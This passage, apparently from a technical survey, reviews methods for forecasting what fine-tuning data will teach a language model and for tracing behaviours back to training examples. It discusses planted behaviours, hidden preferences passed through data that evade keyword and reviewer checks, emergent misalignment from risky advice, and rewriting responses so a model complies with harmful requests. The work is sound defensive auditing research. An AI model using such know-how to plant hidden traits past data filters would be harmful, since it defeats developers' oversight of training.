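Another experiment tested whether the method could reduce one kind of formatting at a time: bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules or dashes. Reducing one usually reduced the others too, so the assumption of independent concepts failed here, and the method was acting on a broader concept of style. Corrections based on sparse autoencoder features were more selective but had less effect on the intended target.

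In the fan fiction case, filtering the matching examples out of the preference data didn't stop DPO from strengthening the behaviour. The supervised fine-tuning data used before DPO contained a much larger group of similar stories, and the team suggests that other preference examples may have strengthened this existing tendency. A forecast can therefore be right about a behaviour even when removing the examples it was based on doesn't prevent that behaviour.

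### The goblin test

To create a test with a known answer, Bhalla and colleagues planted references to goblins in about 5% of both the supervised fine-tuning data and the preference data. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to general test questions. Reward shaping, activation steering, inoculation prompting and token filtering all sharply reduced these mentions. Token filtering worked less well for broader traits such as overconfidence, which don't depend on particular words.

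The test supports Goodfire's claim that the method can fix a known problem, but not its claim that the method can find one. The team removed the goblins using a direction they had built from separate examples with and without goblins, so they already knew what to look for. To test whether the method can find problems, one group could plant a behaviour and another could run the method without knowing what had been planted. A subtler behaviour would also be more informative, because a word search could have found the goblins.

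### Data2Behavior: adding the data to the model's activations

Preference pairs let a forecaster compare two responses to the same prompt, but ordinary fine-tuning data contain only one response per prompt. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a method called *Manipulating Data Features* for forecasting what a model will learn from such data. They call this forecasting task Data2Behavior.

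The method runs each of the n training examples through the untrained model and averages the activations at the last token of each example. At layer l, this gives

h̄(l) = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ(l)

It then asks the model test questions, such as "What is your favourite animal?", while adding this average to the activations in every layer:

new activation = old activation + α h̄(l)

The factor α controls how strongly the training data affect the answer. This change leaves the model's weights fixed, and the forecast is how often the model then mentions the target, for example pandas.

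The training data included number sequences, short answers and other examples. All had passed two checks for any apparent link to the target, a keyword filter and a review by people and language models. GPT-4o found no bias in them even when Wang and colleagues told it about subliminal learning. The results for Qwen3-14B were as follows.

| Target of the hidden preference | Before training | After training | Forecast |
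|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are close. The forecast for Reagan is in the right direction but much too small, at 12.6 percentage points when the actual rise is 89. A developer relying on it might accept the dataset, expecting mentions of Reagan to reach 22%, but would probably reject it if they knew the figure would be 98%.

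Mentions of New York were forecast to rise but fell. Fine-tuning on control data without the hidden preference also reduced them, to 0.8%, so most of the fall seems to come from fine-tuning on this kind of data, not from the preference. Compared with the control, the biased data may have raised mentions slightly. Adding an average activation doesn't capture such general effects of training.

Even the good forecasts are less impressive because Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. If "best" meant the highest rate of mentions, the method could never have forecast a fall, because α = 0 reproduces the rate before training. The forecasts are also sensitive to α. For Reagan, one set of forecasts from eight training examples rose from 15.4% at α = 1 to 21.0% at α = 2, then fell to 2.4% at α = 3 as the model's text became incoherent. To make a real forecast,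 a developer would have to choose α using other datasets and then keep it fixed.

Wang and colleagues replaced any forecast close to the starting rate with zero, using a cutoff that varied with the model and the task. A zero for control data therefore means that the forecast change from the starting rate fell below the cutoff, not that the forecast rate was zero.

### Forecasting unsafe answers

Wang and colleagues also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers to 200 jailbreak prompts. Before training, the rate was 40.75%.

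| Training data | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions that mention safety | 41.85% | 47.25% |
| Harmless instructions that don't mention safety | 44.85% | 52.10% |
| Secure code | 47.85% | 45.05% |
| Insecure code | 45.40% | 44.85% |

All four forecasts correctly predict a rise in the rate, but they rank the datasets badly. The instructions that mention safety have the second-highest forecast and the lowest actual rate. Secure code, which raised the rate most, has one of the two lowest forecasts.

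Results for negative values of α raise a further doubt. For the instructions that mention safety, adding twice the average activation raised the unsafe rate to 47.25%, but subtracting the same amount raised it to 48.00%. A large shift in either direction may simply have disrupted the model's safeguards. For the instructions that don't mention safety, adding raised the rate to 52.10%, while subtracting left it almost unchanged at 40.35%. Developers who use the method should therefore check both signs before they attribute a change to the data.

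The method's main advantage over fine-tuning is speed. In four comparisons, it took 10% to 27% as much GPU time. Four training examples were enough to predict the direction of the Reagan effect, but every example in that dataset came from the biased source. A mixture of biased and ordinary data would need more examples.

### Screening for a known trait

A developer who already knows which trait to worry about can run a more targeted check with a *persona vector*, a direction in activation space that represents a trait such as evil or sycophancy. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, introduced these vectors. An engineer builds one by taking the average activation over responses that show the trait and subtracting the average over neutral responses. Projecting a training response's activations onto the vector then measures how strongly the response shows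 the trait.

Bhalla and colleagues used the same recipe for six traits, including formality, overconfidence and sycophancy. On 200 held-out prompts, the projections separated responses with the trait from neutral ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00. This tests whether the projections can recognise a trait in text written to display it, but it doesn't measure how much a model would acquire the trait by training on that text.

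To forecast what a training response will teach, its projection has to be compared with that of the model's own answer to the same prompt. Suppose a training response has a projection of 3.0 on the sycophancy direction. If the model's own answer has a projection of 2.9, training on the response should add little sycophancy, but if the model's answer has a projection of 0.5, training could add a lot. Subtracting the model's own projection accounts for what the model already does, but it requires generating an answer to every prompt. The method still finds only traits for which someone has built a vector, so it would have missed the fish stories.

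### Forecasting without access to the model

Activation methods require a model's weights, which outside auditors often don't have. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, treat prediction as a judgement from the available evidence. Their benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, has over 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. Each question asks for the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure meaningfully more common.

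The answers came from fine-tuning the models and giving them 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind of failure, with one misaligned option per question. A failure counted as emerging if the model chose the misaligned option significantly more often than before fine-tuning, and by more than the usual drift after harmless fine-tuning. The test set has 426 questions about the five strongest models and datasets that the forecaster had not seen. The failure emerged in 22% of them.

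Frontier language models forecast poorly when simply asked. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, and models that forecast their own behaviour scored 0.45. Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the task into parts. One language model searches the dataset and writes a short report on its harmful patterns. Another uses the report to score how coherently the data push towards each kind of failure. A logistic regression then combines four numbers:

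- how often this kind of failure emerged in other fine-tuning runs,
- the data's score for this failure,
- the data's highest score for any failure,
- how often the model chose the misaligned option before training.

This forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.80. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, was 0.134, compared with 0.173 for a constant forecast of 22%. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers, ranked the cases almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.785. But its Brier score was 0.206, so its probabilities were less accurate than the constant forecast.

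Reading the data contributed less than the headline result may suggest. Without the two scores from the data, the AUROC was still 0.74, because some failures are more common than others. The scores helped most when the kind of failure was fixed and the developer had to choose between datasets, raising the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.79. They didn't help when the dataset was fixed and the model or failure varied. The forecaster mainly estimates how hazardous a dataset is, and is little help in predicting how models will differ in their responses to it.

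Using the forecasts to clean data had mixed results. The system flagged 244 of 1,000 ordinary conversations as risky and removed them. All four models chose misaligned options slightly less often after training on the remaining conversations than after training on the full set. However, removing 244 conversations at random worked better for GPT-4.1, and filtering showed no clear benefit in longer simulated conversations.

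### When a forecast needs a gradient

A weight gradient is the product of an activation and an error, and Data2Behavior uses only the activation. The average activation describes what is in the data, not what the model would have to change to fit it. A dataset that the model already predicts almost perfectly would cause a tiny update but could still have a large average activation.

The other activation methods partly make up for the missing error. In DPO, the preference labels indicate which response training will favour, and every pair has the same overall weight at the start. The persona vector method subtracts the model's own response, which has a similar effect. These substitutes may be enough when the developer wants to find suspicious groups of examples or choose between datasets, since a person can inspect the examples and test the trained model afterwards.

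A gradient has a clearer advantage when what a dataset teaches depends on the model. Data2Behavior's forecasts for pandas were 25.8% for Qwen3-14B and 23.2% for Qwen2.5-32B, but the actual rates were 30.0% and 63.4%. In AlignmentForecastBench, interactions between models and datasets account for up to 40% of the variation in outcomes, though this figure includes noise. A per-example gradient depends on both the model and the data, and gives each example its own score.

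But gradients for a whole dataset take about as much computation as one pass of training, so a developer might prefer to train the model and test it, or to compute gradients for only a sample. A gradient also wouldn't necessarily have predicted the jump to 98.4% for Reagan, because it describes one small training step and the model made three passes over the data.

A researcher could easily compare gradients with average activations directly. For each hidden preference, they could take the gradient that makes the model more likely to answer "Reagan" or "panda" and compute its dot product with the average update from a sample of the training data. If those scores ranked the eventual changes better than average activations did, across several models and with all settings fixed in advance, the extra backward passes would be worthwhile.

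## Tracing a behaviour back to training examples

An auditor has the reverse of the forecasting problem, because they know the behaviour and must find the training examples that taught it. They can rank candidate examples by influence score, but they have to retrain the model without the top-ranked ones to find out whether those examples taught the behaviour.

### The steps of an audit

1. Express the behaviour as a number that changes smoothly with the weights.
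2. Score the training examples, or a large sample of them, by their estimated effect on that number.
3. Read the top-ranked examples alongside some chosen at random.
4. Remove or change the top-ranked examples, retrain from the same starting point, and measure the behaviour on prompts that played no part in the scoring.
5. Do the same with an equally large random set of examples. The top-ranked examples mattered only if changing them had more effect than changing the random ones.

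The first step is harder than it looks. Accuracy can't be the number, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves it exactly the same, so its gradient is zero. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied grammar with pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are grammatical. Let m be the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the other. Their measure is

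loss = −log σ(m), with gradient −σ(−m)∇m

The factor σ(−m) is 0.5 when the model has no preference and 0.007 when m is 5, so the query depends mostly on the pairs that are difficult for the model.

Comparing two sentences also helps to isolate the behaviour, because the gradient for a single sentence also reflects its topic, length and format. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore subtracted each training example's influence on a wrong sentence from its influence on the right one. The subtraction was essential for two of the four grammatical patterns they studied, but made little difference for the other two or for facts.

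### Do the top-ranked examples have the right property?

The simplest test is to plant training examples of a known kind and check whether a method ranks them highest. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran this test on fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They compared three gradient-based methods, two with a curvature correction and one without, against *representation similarity*, which finds training examples whose activations resemble those of the query. The table shows how often the top-ranked example was of the right kind for Llama 2. The guessing rates for the last three tests assume classes of equal size.

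| Test | Guessing | Gradient-based methods | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, half of the data | 50% | 93–95% | 98% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 8% | 0–7% | 98% |
| Same emotion, five classes | 20% | 27–33% | 89% |
| Same sentence transformation, ten classes | 10% | 14–39% | 100% |
| Same type of arithmetic problem, ten classes | 10% | 98–99% | 100% |

When the fine-tuned model explained how to commit insider trading, two of the gradient-based methods ranked a harmless explanation of linear regression first among the training examples, while representation similarity ranked instructions for identity theft first.

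Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failures. The first is that the curvature correction does almost nothing. They argue that a fine-tuned model's Hessian has low rank, so its inverse after damping is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. But that holds only in directions without curvature, and with the usual curvature estimates, training gradients lie in the directions with curvature. In the earlier two-weight example, the correction with damping of 1 still divided one component of the gradient by 101 and the other by 2. Their underlying observation, that the corrected and uncorrected methods gave similar results, is sounder.

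The second reason is that fine-tuning may not have converged. The accuracy of the gradient-based methods fluctuated between checkpoints, while representation similarity stayed accurate.

The third reason, which Li and colleagues consider the most fundamental, is that changes in parameters don't track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the success rate of harmful requests changed by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless data and by 91 with the harmful data. This is a good reason not to judge an update by its length, but a weaker objection to influence functions, which also depend on the update's direction because they multiply the parameter change by the query's gradient.

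Part of the failure may have a simpler explanation. When 8% of the data was harmful, the gradient-based methods did worse than guessing on Llama 2, which suggests a systematic bias. The formula Li and colleagues give doesn't normalise gradients, so a few harmless examples with large gradients could have ranked first for almost every query.

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more controlled test on pretraining. They trained one GPT-2-style model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that contain a given property. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since those answers plausibly depended on the missing sentences. The results below give the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that had the property, for the largest models and the best influence method in each case.

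| Property | Best share among the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "there are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" that need a negation | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| A fact, model trained on mixed public-domain text | 35% |
| A fact, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC, which corrects for curvature, was the best method for all four grammatical patterns, and plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. The comparison used a single random seed.

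Many of the other top-ranked sentences were relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" lacks a reflexive pronoun, but it links "boy" with a masculine word. For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to normalisation, which corrects for long gradients but can introduce a bias by giving a single name more weight in a short text.

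### Does removing the top-ranked examples change the behaviour?

An example can lack a property and still help teach it, so neither of these tests shows whether the scores are right. Dai and colleagues checked the scores by retraining. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside every sentence that directly contained it, then removed from the rest the 60,000 sentences with the highest influence scores, about 2.5% of the corpus. They did this for five small language models with 67 million parameters each.

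Removing these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for every phenomenon and every model. The median difference was about 12 percentage points, with a range of 3 to 44. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but lowered accuracy on another phenomenon by only 0.3.

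Dai and colleagues also removed the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the queries, as ranked by *BM25*, a standard text-search formula that gives more weight to rare words. This did less damage, as did removing 60,000 sentences that directly contained the phenomenon. They could test the latter for only five phenomena, though, and many other direct examples stayed in the data. A sentence such as "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" can thus affect how a model handles reflexive pronouns in much more complicated sentences.

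This is the strongest evidence that influence scores find data that matters to a language model, but it has limits. The largest drops were generally for phenomena the models had barely learned, including one where their accuracy was 31%. The queries and the test sentences came from the same templates, so the selected data may partly support those templates rather than the grammar in general. The validation needed 270 models and about 5,700 GPU-hours, which rules out a similar check on a large model.

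An audit of a more realistic model was less successful. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviours that had become more common, such as using bold text, presenting both sides and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC, activations, a probe and a language model that read each one, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained.

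Refusing harmful requests was the only behaviour that targeted removal clearly reduced more than random removal did. About 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings", but removing the top 10% of examples didn't stop the model from validating feelings. Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that OLMo had already learned them as parts of an assistant persona, and that almost any assistant data brings out the whole persona. If so, no small set of fine-tuning examples is responsible for these behaviours.

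To check that the methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then removed 6,000 examples from this mixture.

| Method | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
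| Activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0% |

EK-FAC found slightly more of the bad examples than the activation method but reduced misalignment much less. With 800 answers per model, sampling error is only about one percentage point, although retraining with a different random seed could add more variation. Some bad examples may also do more harm than others, in which case the number a method finds is a poor measure of its success.

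It is not very surprising that the judge did best, because risky financial advice is easy to recognise by reading it. Still, the result means that an auditor should try reading the data, or having a model read it, before computing gradients. EK-FAC took about two hours on eight H200 processors. The judge cost more than EK-FAC across five behaviours, and retraining cost more than any of the scoring methods.

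### Scoring examples against a concept

Some of these failures may come from the query. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss on an answer with the strength of a concept inside the model. Let v be the direction for that concept, such as a persona vector, and a(x) the activation for a test input x. The strength of the concept is c(x) = v·a(x). By the earlier derivation, giving training example z a little extra weight ε changes it by

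change in c(x) ≈ −ε ∇c(x)ᵀH⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the loss on z. Apart from the sign and ε, the right-hand side is the Concept Influence score. Only the query's gradient differs from an ordinary influence function.

In one example from Kowal and colleagues, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending an illegal weapon, and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. They grouped the influential training data by sparse autoencoder features. The leading features concerned legal terms, tax relief and food when they used the ordinary score, but oppression, conspiracy theories and crime when they used the concept score.

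Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on four datasets in which half the examples were flawed: abnormal opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and faulty arithmetic. They removed the top-ranked examples, retrained, and had a language model rate how evil the new model's answers were. Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four. Training on only the top-ranked 10–20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on the full dataset.

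The full method is no faster than an ordinary influence function, but Kowal and colleagues derive cheaper versions by dropping parts of the formula:

- Replace H with the identity matrix. The score becomes vᵀM∇ₐL(z), where ∇ₐL(z) is the activation gradient for the training example. The matrix M describes how a weight change prompted by z would affect the activation for x.
- Replace M with the identity matrix too, which leaves vᵀ∇ₐL(z).
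- Replace the activation gradient with the difference between the activations for the training response and for the model's own response. This is the persona-vector forecast from the previous section.
- Leave out the model's own response, so that the score is just v·a(z).

For 1,000 examples, the full method took 1,170 seconds (excluding the curvature calculation), the third version 142 and the last 57. Kowal and colleagues call the faster versions first-order approximations, but dropping M discards all information about how the two inputs share weights. The third step also relies on a rough analogy between a gradient and a difference in activations.

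The two versions that need the least computation did well when the flawed data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice, but were unreliable otherwise. The last version sometimes failed completely to find the faulty arithmetic. But on a real dataset of assistant conversations, that version did best. Training on the 5% of examples it rated safest matched the full dataset's instruction-following score of 67 and lowered the evil score from 2.3 to 0.8. An auditor could therefore start with the version that needs the least computation, and compute gradients when the suspected cause looks nothing like the behaviour.

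### Rewriting examples instead of removing them

Removing an example only takes away what it taught. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing its response would have more effect. They studied *abstention*, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Their query was the average log-probability of the right response to 300 such questions. For four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they took the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the highest scores and the 2.5% with the lowest, then deleted them, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and replaced the responses.

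Deleting or doubling the examples had weak effects that sometimes went the wrong way, even though influence functions are supposed to predict what these changes do. Replacing the responses with refusals to answer made the model abstain more often, and replacing them with direct answers made it abstain less often. Both effects were larger and lasted longer than when Luo and colleagues rewrote random examples.

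The scores were evidently useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, but this doesn't show that they accurately estimated what the original responses taught. A rewritten response has a new gradient, so the original score no longer applies to it. Many of the selected prompts were unanswerable questions, such as a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, so teaching a model to abstain on them is close to training it directly on the target behaviour.

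Topic doesn't fully explain the result. Luo and colleagues also selected examples by how strongly the model's activations represented unanswerability. Rewriting these examples to discourage abstention worked about as well as rewriting the influence-selected ones, but rewriting them to encourage abstention worked much less well. Many of the responses probably abstained already, which left little to change.

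A second experiment on refusing harmful requests supported the selection less clearly. The table shows safety scores for OLMo 2 7B after Luo and colleagues rewrote responses to comply with harmful requests. Higher scores are better.

| Examples rewritten to comply | HarmBench | WildJailbreak, harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Highest influence | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Lowest influence | 0.58 | 0.47 |
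| Random | 0.63 | 0.35 |

On WildJailbreak, random examples did almost as much damage as those with the highest influence, and more than those with the lowest. Rewriting the highest-influence examples as refusals improved safety, but the score on XSTest, which penalises refusals of harmless requests, fell from 0.52 to 0.25. A developer who repairs a model this way should test for unwanted refusals as well as for the original fault.

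### Training on the output and watching the data

An auditor can also compute influence scores in the opposite direction, by training briefly on one output and measuring how the loss on each training example changes. If the auditor takes a small step δ = −ηH⁻¹g′, where g′ is the output's gradient, the loss on a training example with gradient g changes by about −η gᵀH⁻¹g′. Because H is symmetric, this is the same product that describes the example's influence on the output. This method doesn't require computing a gradient for any training example.

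*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) makes two copies of the model and trains each for ten steps, one to make the output being traced more likely and the other to make it less likely. The method uses only a diagonal approximation of the curvature. A training example's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies.

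Using both directions helps cancel the second-order terms. If the copies are at θ + δ and θ − δ, these terms are the same for both, so the difference in loss is 2gᵀδ. Ten separate steps won't be perfectly symmetric, but these terms should still partly cancel.

The main test takes one training step on the top-ranked examples and measures how much the output's probability changes in either direction. With the top three examples from a Wikipedia model, the average change was 101% for the two-way method, 83% when the copy only unlearned the output, and 91% for BM25. With only the top example, BM25 did better, at 159% compared with 134% for the two-way method. The two-way method's advantage was much larger for a model trained on novels, where style matters more than shared words. With 20 examples, the change was 471% for the two-way method and 104% for BM25.

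This test is close to the method itself, since both measure the effect of short training steps. Retraining provides more independent evidence. Berdoz and colleagues removed 20 to 100 top-ranked passages and retrained. The loss on the outputs rose most when their method had ranked the passages, but they checked only four outputs. The absolute value also doesn't show whether an example made the output more or less likely, which an auditor would need to know before deleting it. Every query requires two passes over the training data, so they consider the method impractical for industrial models.

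### When similarity search is enough

Similarity search takes much less compute than any of these methods. BM25 is often the right first tool for an auditor who wants the source of a phrase or a simple fact. In Sindlinger and colleagues' test, it found reflexive pronouns perfectly because "himself" and "herself" are easy to search for. On other properties, it matched the best influence method or did worse. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25 beats gradient-based methods on some published benchmarks and loses to them on others.

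For a behaviour a reader would recognise, such as giving harmful instructions, activations or a language model will probably find the training examples behind it more reliably than gradients. Gradients are more promising when the responsible data doesn't resemble the behaviour, as with Dai and colleagues' grammar sentences or the faulty arithmetic that made a model evil.

An auditor can't assume that a method that takes little compute will rank training documents the same way as one that takes a lot. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026). For each output, they trained a small classifier to use one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods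 came from the same family, such as two that use gradients. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between text search and text embeddings.

Even the high figures need careful interpretation, because the classifier can learn to reverse a ranking. Two methods that rank the documents in exactly opposite orders would score 100%. This probably explains why gradient similarity and a curvature-corrected method predicted each other well although their rankings had almost no correlation on average. If the two methods had put 75% of pairs in the same order, their rank correlation would have been 0.5. They may therefore agree for some outputs and disagree about the sign for others, which would confuse examples that encourage a behaviour with examples that discourage it.

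Schoenegger and Roth didn't retrain any models to see which ranking was right. A partial check that takes little compute is to paraphrase a training example and see whether the paraphrase's gradient is closer to the original's than to those of texts with similar wording. *Select or Project?* (2026) treats passing this check as necessary, but not sufficient, for trusting a method to rank influence.

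### What a high score supports

A high similarity score means that two texts are alike according to the model or a text-search formula. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which builds such a search into a model, explicitly does not claim that the retrieved examples caused the output. An influence score is causal, but it covers only the effect of a small change in one example's weight.

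Removing a group of examples can have little effect even when every score is correct. Suppose a behaviour starts with log-odds of −3, and each of 200 documents adds 0.05. The total is 7, so the model shows the behaviour 99.9% of the time. If the 50 documents that an audit ranks highest are removed, the other 150 still add 7.5. The log-odds fall to 4.5, and the model still shows the behaviour 98.9% of the time.

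A high score is therefore a reason to retrain the model without the high-scoring examples, preferably in several training runs. Even if removing them has no effect, they may have contributed, because other examples may teach the same thing or the model may have learned the behaviour at an earlier stage of training. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that relying on the scores alone could lead to unwarranted blame or unfair payments to the owners of training data.

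## Following examples and weights through training

An audit of a finished model can't show when it learned something or how easily. Suppose a trained classifier assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of two training examples' labels. It may have learned one on its first pass through the data, because hundreds of other examples resemble it, and the other only after dozens of passes, by memorising a wrong label. Both now have tiny losses and tiny gradients. To tell them apart, a developer needs *checkpoints*, which are copies of the parameters saved during training.

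*Training-dynamics probes* measure how a model's predictions, loss or gradient on an example change during training. Researchers developed the best-known probes between 2018 and 2021 for classifiers, which usually train for many *epochs*, or passes through the same data.

### The main probes

A *forgetting event* happens when a classifier gets an example right at one point in training and wrong the next time:

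forgetting events = number of times t at which correct(t) = 1 and correct(t + 1) = 0

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, checked whether the network classified each example correctly whenever it came up in a training batch. In five training runs, the network never forgot 92% of MNIST's handwritten digits once it had learned them, compared with only 31% of CIFAR-10 photographs. When they randomly changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the images the network forgot most often were ones with changed labels.

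*Dataset cartography* uses the probability pₑ that the model gives to an example's label at the end of each epoch e. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, place each example on a map by the mean and the spread of this probability over E epochs:

confidence μ = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ
variability σ = √[(1/E) Σₑ (pₑ − μ)²]

Examples with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn, those with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn, and those with high variability are ambiguous. Training a language model on only the most ambiguous third of a commonsense reasoning dataset raised its accuracy on a different test from 86.0% to 87.6%, but lowered its accuracy on the original test by a percentage point. When Swayamdipta and colleagues used only the most ambiguous 17%, training failed completely until they replaced a tenth of these examples with easy ones.

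Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, wanted to find important examples within a few epochs. They proposed two scores, each averaged over several training runs:

GraNd = average of ‖∇L(x, y)‖
EL2N = average of ‖p − y‖

GraNd is the average length of the per-example gradient. EL2N is the length of the error p − y, where p lists the class probabilities and y has a 1 for the label and 0 elsewhere. Computing it needs no backward pass. Training on the half of CIFAR-10 with the highest EL2N scores gave the same accuracy as training on all of it. However, when only 40% of the images were kept, the best selection left out about 500 with the very highest scores. Such images tended to be outliers, photographed from odd angles or mislabelled.

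Paul and colleagues originally reported that GraNd worked even before training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, could not reproduce this and found a software bug that loaded the latest checkpoint when step 0 was requested, so the "untrained" networks were trained ones. Kirsch also explained that GraNd fails before training because it mostly ranks images by the size of their pixel values. A linear classifier's gradient is the error times the input, and before training the errors are similar for all examples. Paul and colleagues have since corrected their paper, and both scores still work a few epochs into training.

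*Variance of gradients* (VoG) uses input gradients, so it doesn't describe a would-be update. Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020), in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, compute the gradient S of the label's score with respect to each pixel at K checkpoints. With μ as a pixel's average gradient, VoG is proportional to

average over pixels of (1/K) Σₜ (Sₜ − μ)²

Agarwal and colleagues then standardise the VoG score within each class. The meaning of the score reverses during training. Images with high scores had the lowest error rates when they computed it from the first three epochs, and the highest when they computed it from the last three. *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet* (2024) adapts VoG to text by using token embeddings instead of pixels.

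### Three examples over five epochs

The table uses invented probabilities for a classifier with two classes. With two classes, EL2N for a single run is √2(1 − p).

| Example | Probability of its label, epochs 1–5 | Confidence | Variability | Forgetting events | EL2N, epoch 1 | EL2N, epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.60, 0.85, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Hard | 0.30, 0.55, 0.40, 0.65, 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
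| Mislabelled | 0.20, 0.08, 0.05, 0.12, 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0 | 1.13 | 1.34 |

Confidence separates the easy, hard and mislabelled examples. EL2N barely distinguishes the hard example from the mislabelled one after the first epoch, but does so clearly by the third, when the classifier has learned enough from other examples to contradict the wrong label. The easy and mislabelled examples have the same number of forgetting events, because the classifier never learned the wrong label and so could not forget it. Toneva and colleagues therefore rank examples that are never learned as if the network had forgotten them infinitely often. VoG can't be calculated from these probabilities, and it wouldn't separate the examples in a linear classifier, where the input gradient of the score is just the weights and so is the same for every example.

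The probes fail when a correct label is as hard to learn as a wrong one. A photograph of a rare dog breed, with nothing similar in the data, could have the same five probabilities as the mislabelled example. *MANTRA* (2025) removes high-loss examples during training to limit the damage from wrong labels, but a rule like this can also discard rare examples with correct labels.

Swayamdipta and colleagues tested confidence by flipping 1% of the labels in their commonsense dataset. A classifier that used only confidence found the flipped labels perfectly, but they all came from easy examples, so the test didn't include the difficult comparison. On the original data, two of the researchers relabelled 50 examples that the classifier had flagged and 50 that it hadn't. They judged 67% of the flagged examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others.

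Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, give a real case of the confusion. They tracked *entropy*, which measures how uncertain a prediction is, for two images of moles, and the curves were almost identical even though one image was correctly labelled but hard and the other was mislabelled as melanoma. Their remedy counts entropy as positive when the prediction matches the label and negative when it doesn't, then sums it over all epochs. The three examples above would score 1.45, 0.55 and −1.96. But a confident prediction has almost no entropy, so a mislabelled example for which the model predicts another label with 99% confidence in every epoch would score only −0.28, and can look less suspicious than one with less confident predictions.

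Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared many such scores on images and tabular data. No score was always best, but the most reliable one averages each class's probability over all epochs, then compares the label's average with the highest average among the other classes. With two classes, this gives the same ranking as cartography's confidence, so the 2020 idea still works well.

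### The probes on language models

Language-model pretraining often uses each text only once, so there are no repeated epochs to average over. A developer can still measure the loss on fixed texts at several checkpoints. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) follows concepts instead of individual examples and finds that learning and later forgetting vary widely between concepts.

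The classic probes suit fine-tuning better, and much of the recent work applies them to text classifiers. *As easy as PIE* (2025) uses EL2N to study BERT models after *pruning*, which removes some of their weights. Disagreements between pruned and unpruned models were concentrated among the examples with the highest EL2N scores. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) applies the idea of a map to preference pairs, but looks for pairs whose responses are consistently good.

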